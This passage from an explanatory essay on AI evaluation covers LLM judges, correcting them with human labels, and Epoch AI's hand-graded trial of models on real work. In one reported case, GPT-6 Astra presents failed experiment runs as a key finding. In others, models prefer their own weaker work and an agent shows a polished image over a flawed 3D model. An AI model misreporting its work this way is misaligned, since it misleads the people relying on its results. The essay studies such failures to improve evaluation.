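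These intervals contain the true figure, but they are wide. The 1,000 expert labels that supplied the error rates would have given an estimate of 65%, plus or minus 3 points, on their own. The method is therefore useful mainly when the error rates come from one set of items and the developer wants to estimate accuracy on another. The minimums must then also hold on the new items, and Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed how much a judge's sensitivity can change between systems.

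### Rankings without accuracies

Ranking systems takes less information than measuring each one's accuracy. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that pass/fail verdicts can rank systems correctly even when nobody knows the judge's error rates. This requires the judge to have the same error rates on every system and to be more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one. A higher pass rate then means higher accuracy, though the size of the accuracy gap remains unknown.

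With three or more possible scores, even the ranking can be impossible to determine. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3, with these results:

| System | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average if the judge is perfect | Average if the judge gives 1 to a fifth of answers that deserve 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| B | 20% | 55% | 25% | 2.05 | 2.19 |

The judge treats both systems alike in each case, but A is better in one and B is better in the other. Vossler and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation under different assumptions about the judge to see whether the ranking changes.

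### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels for a small random sample allow a developer to measure a judge's bias on the system in question. *Prediction-powered inference* combines these labels with a large number of the judge's verdicts:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200, chosen at random, and pass 140 of them, while the judge passes 156 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 16/200, or 8 points, too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%. If the judge and the people disagree on 24 of the 200 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 4.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 360 human labels.

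The estimate is unbiased whatever the source of the judge's errors, even if the judge favours models from its own family or shares errors with every other model. The method measures the judge's bias separately for each system, so the bias need not be the same for all of them. It does require correct human labels for a random sample of answers.

A high agreement rate does not remove the need for this correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right on 95% of each system's answers can still overrate one system by 5 percentage points and underrate another by 5. It could therefore rank two systems in the wrong order even when their true accuracies differ by almost 10 points, and leading models often differ by only a few.

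### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge's verdicts are worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

no matter how many answers the judge grades. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and 0.9 gives 5.3.

Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the system they grade. Let b be the share of the system's answers that are correct, and let A be the share of the judge's verdicts on those answers that are correct. If

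0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. A developer who would need 400 labels without the judge still needs at least 200 with it.

For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge also gives 900 correct verdicts. The verdicts are most useful if all 100 of the judge's errors are correct answers that it fails. It then fails 200 answers, half of them correct, and every answer it passes is correct. The variance of the true scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the verdicts are known, only the 200 failed answers are still uncertain, so the remaining variance averages 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The factor is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, and any other arrangement of the errors gives less.

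The theorem has several conditions:

- The true scores and the judge's scores are both pass or fail. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- People label a simple random sample. Sampling separately from different groups of questions can do somewhat better, though in their tests of leading models it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels either.
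- The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. A method that assumes independent or constant errors can need fewer labels, but it may be biased if the assumption is false.
- The judge is right no more often than the system. This can fail when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

The last condition matters most in practice. If a system is right 80% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time, the factor can reach 4. The best judges described earlier were right more than 90% of the time on questions with checkable answers, so they could save more than half the labels when grading a much weaker system. The limit applies when a developer wants to evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge.

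High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any labels. The judge described earlier, which passes 90% of answers at random, is right 82% of the time and has no overall bias, but its correlation with the truth is zero, so it saves none.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for real models on MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass/fail scores, it stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

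Choosing a good labeller takes far fewer labels than measuring its accuracy precisely. When Berti-Equille used 20 labelled MMLU questions to pick one of the 13 agents, the chosen agent averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for giving each base model one vote. Picking an agent this way also beat every method of combining votes on TruthfulQA and ARC. Feeding even a fifth of the MMLU answers into the combined estimate changed accuracy on the remaining questions by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

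## Reading the work by hand

A developer can ask people to read a sample of the outputs and describe what is right and wrong with them, instead of correcting a score with human labels. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, did this in 2026 with models that attempted its own everyday work. Two models roughly level on its benchmark index came out 17 points apart on this work, and none of the six models in that round met its standard for employees on any task. Reading by hand assumes that the readers can recognise good work, that they read a fair sample, and that they apply the same criteria throughout. These assumptions are usually easier to check than one about how a model makes errors. But people can read only a limited number of outputs, and a small sample can easily miss a rare failure.

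### Epoch AI's trial

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a researcher there, proposed picking tasks that people regularly do at work, judging subjectively how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. He first tried this on his own job, and the AI failed all the tasks he gave it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists these areas as graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against the rubric it would use for an employee's work, and a model's score was the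 share of rubric items it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. The table compares the leading models' hand-graded scores with their positions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Average hand-graded score |
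|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Anyone who uses the index to choose a model for Epoch's work assumes that models with similar benchmark results do similarly well on that work. The October scores fit this assumption, but the November scores don't. Even among benchmarks, a single number can hide large differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

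The 17-point gap is uncertain because it comes from a small number of tasks. The October round had 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. A 17-point gap would then be only just large enough to rule out luck in the choice of tasks.

### What the averages left out

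A model could average 65% over 11 tasks by scoring 65% on each one. Another could reach the same average by doing seven tasks perfectly and almost completely failing the other four. An employer could hand over seven tasks to the second model and none to the first. Hong and colleagues report results like the first model's, in that every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that models may have earned most of their points on the easier rubric items, so 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job.

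Reading the work showed what was wrong with it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result looked clear and interesting to anyone who read only the conclusions, and a reader could recognise the mistake only by looking at how the experiment worked. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph too crowded to communicate effectively. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

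The November report describes similar weaknesses in the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This could be self-preference or a failure to see why the human version was better, but either way a model reviewing its own draft would probably keep the worse version. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

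An average of automatic scores can hide a serious error in the same way. *Lexara-RF*, which scores AI agents that answer questions with charts, gives the example of a request for the ten most profitable customers of 2023. The agent plotted sales instead of profit, but the chart still averaged 89% on eight visual metrics because it got full marks on five of them, for things like the chart type and the axes. The error did show up in the scores for using the right fields (50%) and for the factual accuracy of the accompanying text (30%). But a developer who looked only at the chart's average would have thought the chart was good. A one-sentence note that it plotted sales instead of profit would be enough to reject it.

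### Passing the tests without being usable

Automatic tests check whether software does what it should, but the people who maintain it need more than that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. When people reviewed the code that passed, they found none that a maintainer could accept without changes. Common problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting.

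That model is old now, and newer ones write much better code. But the comparison shows that anyone relying on a test score has to assume that code that passes is also acceptable in the ways the tests don't cover. A developer can check that assumption by reading some of the code that passed.

More recent evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

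The Decoder describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, although the 3D model itself was flawed. A person or an LLM judge who saw only the picture would have rated the project too highly, so reading by hand has to include opening the files, running the code or repeating a calculation.

### Reading the cases where two metrics disagree

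Someone with two automatic metrics can save time by reading only the outputs whose two scores differ. *Lexara-RF* did this for 120 chart responses, each scored once against reference answers and once without them. The two scores differed by more than 0.15 on 36 responses. Two people independently sorted these into three groups, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, and then discussed their disagreements.

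| What the readers found | Share |
|---|---|
| A valid alternative to the reference answer | 44% |
| The same information in different words | 32% |
| A true error | 24% |

The metrics disagreed on 36 responses, and reading the responses suggests that most of these disagreements arose because the questions had several good answers. A developer who saw only the number of disagreements might have concluded that the reference-free scores were unreliable.

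The percentages are hard to interpret precisely, however, because the counts aren't reported. No whole number of responses out of 36 comes to 32% or 24%, so the percentages must be out of some other total. For example, 11, 8 and 6 cases out of 25 would give all three figures exactly.

Reading only the responses on which two metrics disagree can miss errors that both metrics make. If both give a high score to a bad response, nobody reads it. To find such errors, a developer also needs to read some responses on which the metrics agree.

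### When the readers are wrong

A human reader is also a judge with a sensitivity and a specificity, and both can be low on difficult work. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, but the graders at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes, which the model had found.

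Mistakes like these matter more as models improve. Suppose two models attempt 50 problems, and three of the expert solutions are wrong, all for problems that both models solved. If the stronger model makes one real error, it appears to score 46 out of 50, and three of its four apparent errors are the experts'. If the weaker model makes 20 real errors, only three of its 23 apparent errors are the experts'.

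Other expert-written tests have had the same trouble. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. The faulty problems had apparently lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts. When a reader's mistakes affect all models similarly, they distort a comparison between models less than a claim about how good any one model is.

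Readers without special training can also get worse at recognising AI output as newer models are released. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test in which US adults tried to identify AI-generated images. They were right about 71% of the time for images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, for images from models released since 2025.

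One way to test readers is to include some outputs with known faults and count how many they catch. If they catch 18 of 20, a clean report is some evidence that the other outputs don't have such faults. If they catch 6, they need more time, better tools or more expertise. The test works only for faults that somebody knows how to create, so it can't measure how well readers detect kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of. It also helps to let the author of a solution, including an AI model, argue that the grader is wrong. Readers then have to check whether the argument is sound, because a persuasive explanation can make them accept a bad answer.

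### Which tasks and outputs people read

Even if readers judge every output correctly, their results can mislead if they read the wrong outputs. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to study what AI still can't do. But it means we can't use the finding that no model met the standard on any task to estimate what share of Epoch's work AI can do.

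A different selection of tasks can also change which model comes first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they expect the most advanced models to matter less there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark but was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch's trial. Both results can be correct, because a model can be better at law and worse at designing graphics, so a company choosing a model needs a sample of its own work.

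Once a company has decided which outputs it cares about, drawing some at random prevents anyone from choosing the best or worst ones. The size of the sample then limits what it can show. Suppose people read 30 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and failures occur independently, the chance of this is

(1 − p)³⁰

Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

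so a system that fails almost one time in ten could still pass. A handy approximation is that no failures in n outputs allows a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 30 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the readers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, they notice failures at half the true rate, so a clean sample of 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but 30 clean outputs are far too few for one that gives doses of medicine.

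A deliberate search for failures can find rare ones much faster than random sampling, as the search for contradictions in chess engines did. It shows that a failure is possible and what it looks like, but not how often users will encounter it. A developer who uses both methods should report their results separately.

### Criteria that change during reading

People often don't know what they are looking for until they have read some outputs. Suppose a reader goes through 40 reports from system A and then 40 from system B, and each system invents a source in 8 of its reports. The reader finds one invented source by accident in the first 20 reports and checks every source after that. If A's faulty reports are evenly spread, the reader will find about 4 or 5 of them and all 8 of B's, so B will look almost twice as bad.

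Mixing the two systems' reports and hiding which system wrote each one would spread the missed faults over both systems. The reader could also recheck the first 20 reports. Neither step requires knowing the right answers, so this assumption is easier to deal with than most of those in the previous sections.

Another solution is to fix the categories in advance. In a second reading of 90 responses, *Lexara-RF* had two people use a list of 11 kinds of failure, which the developers had drawn up independently of their metrics. The readers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. But readers using a fixed list may force a new kind of failure into a category where it doesn't belong. One compromise is to develop the categories by reading a first batch, fix them, and then count failures only in a second batch that nobody has read. The first batch can still supply examples.

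Readers can disagree even when the criteria are stable, because some outputs, like the toxic comments in the section on single judges, have more than one reasonable rating. Readers should report these cases separately instead of forcing a single rating.

### When to read and when to use a score

Reading the work by hand and describing what it shows is better than using a score when the score's assumption has failed or can't be tested, and a plausible failure would change the decision. If someone has checked that the assumption holds for the systems being judged, the score is the better choice.

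The second condition for reading is there because an imperfect score can be good enough. Suppose a developer has to choose between two systems and is confident that an LLM judge passes at least 90% of good answers and fails at least 80% of bad ones, whichever system wrote them. The method of reporting intervals from the previous section then gives these ranges:

| Judge's pass rates | Accuracy of the first system | Accuracy of the second system | Better system |
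|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 60% | 81–94% | 50–67% | The first |
| 75% and 70% | 69–83% | 62.5–78% | Could be either |

In the first row, the first system is better anywhere in the range, so the developer doesn't need to know the judge's exact error rates. In the second row, the choice depends on error rates that the developer doesn't know, so it is worth reading some of the answers or measuring the judge's error rates on each system. If the developer isn't confident about the minimums either, the choice is uncertain even in the first row.

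Epoch wanted to know whether to hand tasks over to AI. It couldn't tell from the benchmark index, because two models with about the same position on the index performed very differently, and even the better one didn't meet the standard. Reading the work also supported Epoch's decision to partly automate its simple charts.

Reading 100 outputs at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. An LLM judge can grade thousands in that time for a few dollars, but grading more outputs doesn't help if the judge consistently misses the same fault. If the developer drew the 100 outputs at random, the readers' verdicts can also serve as the human labels for correcting the judge's score, so the same eight hours produce both an estimate of the system's quality and a description of its outputs.

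The rule also relies on assumptions, but they are easier to check. A developer can make a sample fair by drawing it at random, and can check the readers with a second reader or with planted faults, whereas checking whether two models make independent errors requires the correct answers. Reading fails when the work is too difficult for any available reader. People who can't follow a proof learn little by reading it, and a proof checker, which relies on a precise assumption that people can verify, is much better. If no such tool exists and the score's assumption is also untested, the developer shouldn't claim to know how good the work is.

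A more serious worry is that descriptions are easy to slant. An author can choose a few embarrassing mistakes or impressive successes, and readers will remember them better than a table, whereas a fixed scoring program gives everyone the same result. An author can guard against this by deciding which outputs to read before seeing them and reporting on all of them, which also lets others repeat the reading. Without these steps, a collection of examples can show that a failure happens but not that it is typical.

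Reading is also poor at detecting small differences. If people read 100 outputs from each of two systems and about 20% of each contain a fault, the margin of error on the difference is 11 points. A developer checking whether yesterday's change improved a system by two points therefore needs a score or far more readers. It makes sense to use the score for daily changes and read a new sample from time to time, especially after a large improvement like the one that broke the summary faithfulness metrics.

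### What to put in the report

A useful description of a reading can be short. Here is an invented one for a company whose AI system answers customers' emails:

> We drew 60 replies at random from the 4,000 that the system sent in the first week of October. Two members of the support team read all 60 separately, without seeing the automatic scores. In 54 cases they agreed on whether the reply contained a fault, and they settled the other six by discussion. They found no fault in 47 replies. Of the other 13, seven answered a different question from the one the customer had asked, four quoted an old refund policy, and two promised a delivery date that the company couldn't meet. In a typical case, a customer asked how to cancel an order and got instructions for returning it. One reply correctly pointed out a billing error that our staff had missed.

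This works out to about 22% of replies containing a fault, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 34%. The counts of each kind of fault are more useful for deciding what to do. The company could correct the four refund replies by updating a document, but the seven that misunderstood the question may require a better model. The two delivery promises may matter most, although they are the least common.

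Describing how the replies were sampled helps others judge which replies the result applies to. A sample from one week in October is weak evidence about replies during the Christmas rush. Naming the readers' jobs helps others judge whether those readers could recognise a fault, and the 54 initial agreements show how much of the result depended on discussion.

A typical example lets outsiders disagree with the readers' judgement. Without one, a description such as "answered a different question" could mean anything from a slight misunderstanding to a completely irrelevant reply. A contrary example makes it harder for an author to oversimplify the evidence. In Epoch's trial, the data centre analysis and the automated charts were the contrary examples.

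The report should also count the outputs that nobody could judge. Some projects were missing from Fable 5's results on the Remote Labor Index. The Decoder reports that its automation rate would be 14.6% instead of 15.8% if it had failed all of them. These figures imply that about 8% of projects were missing, so the rate would have been about 22% if it had succeeded at all of them. Fable 5 would rank first in the comparison even at 14.6%, but the missing projects make its automation rate much less certain than its rank.
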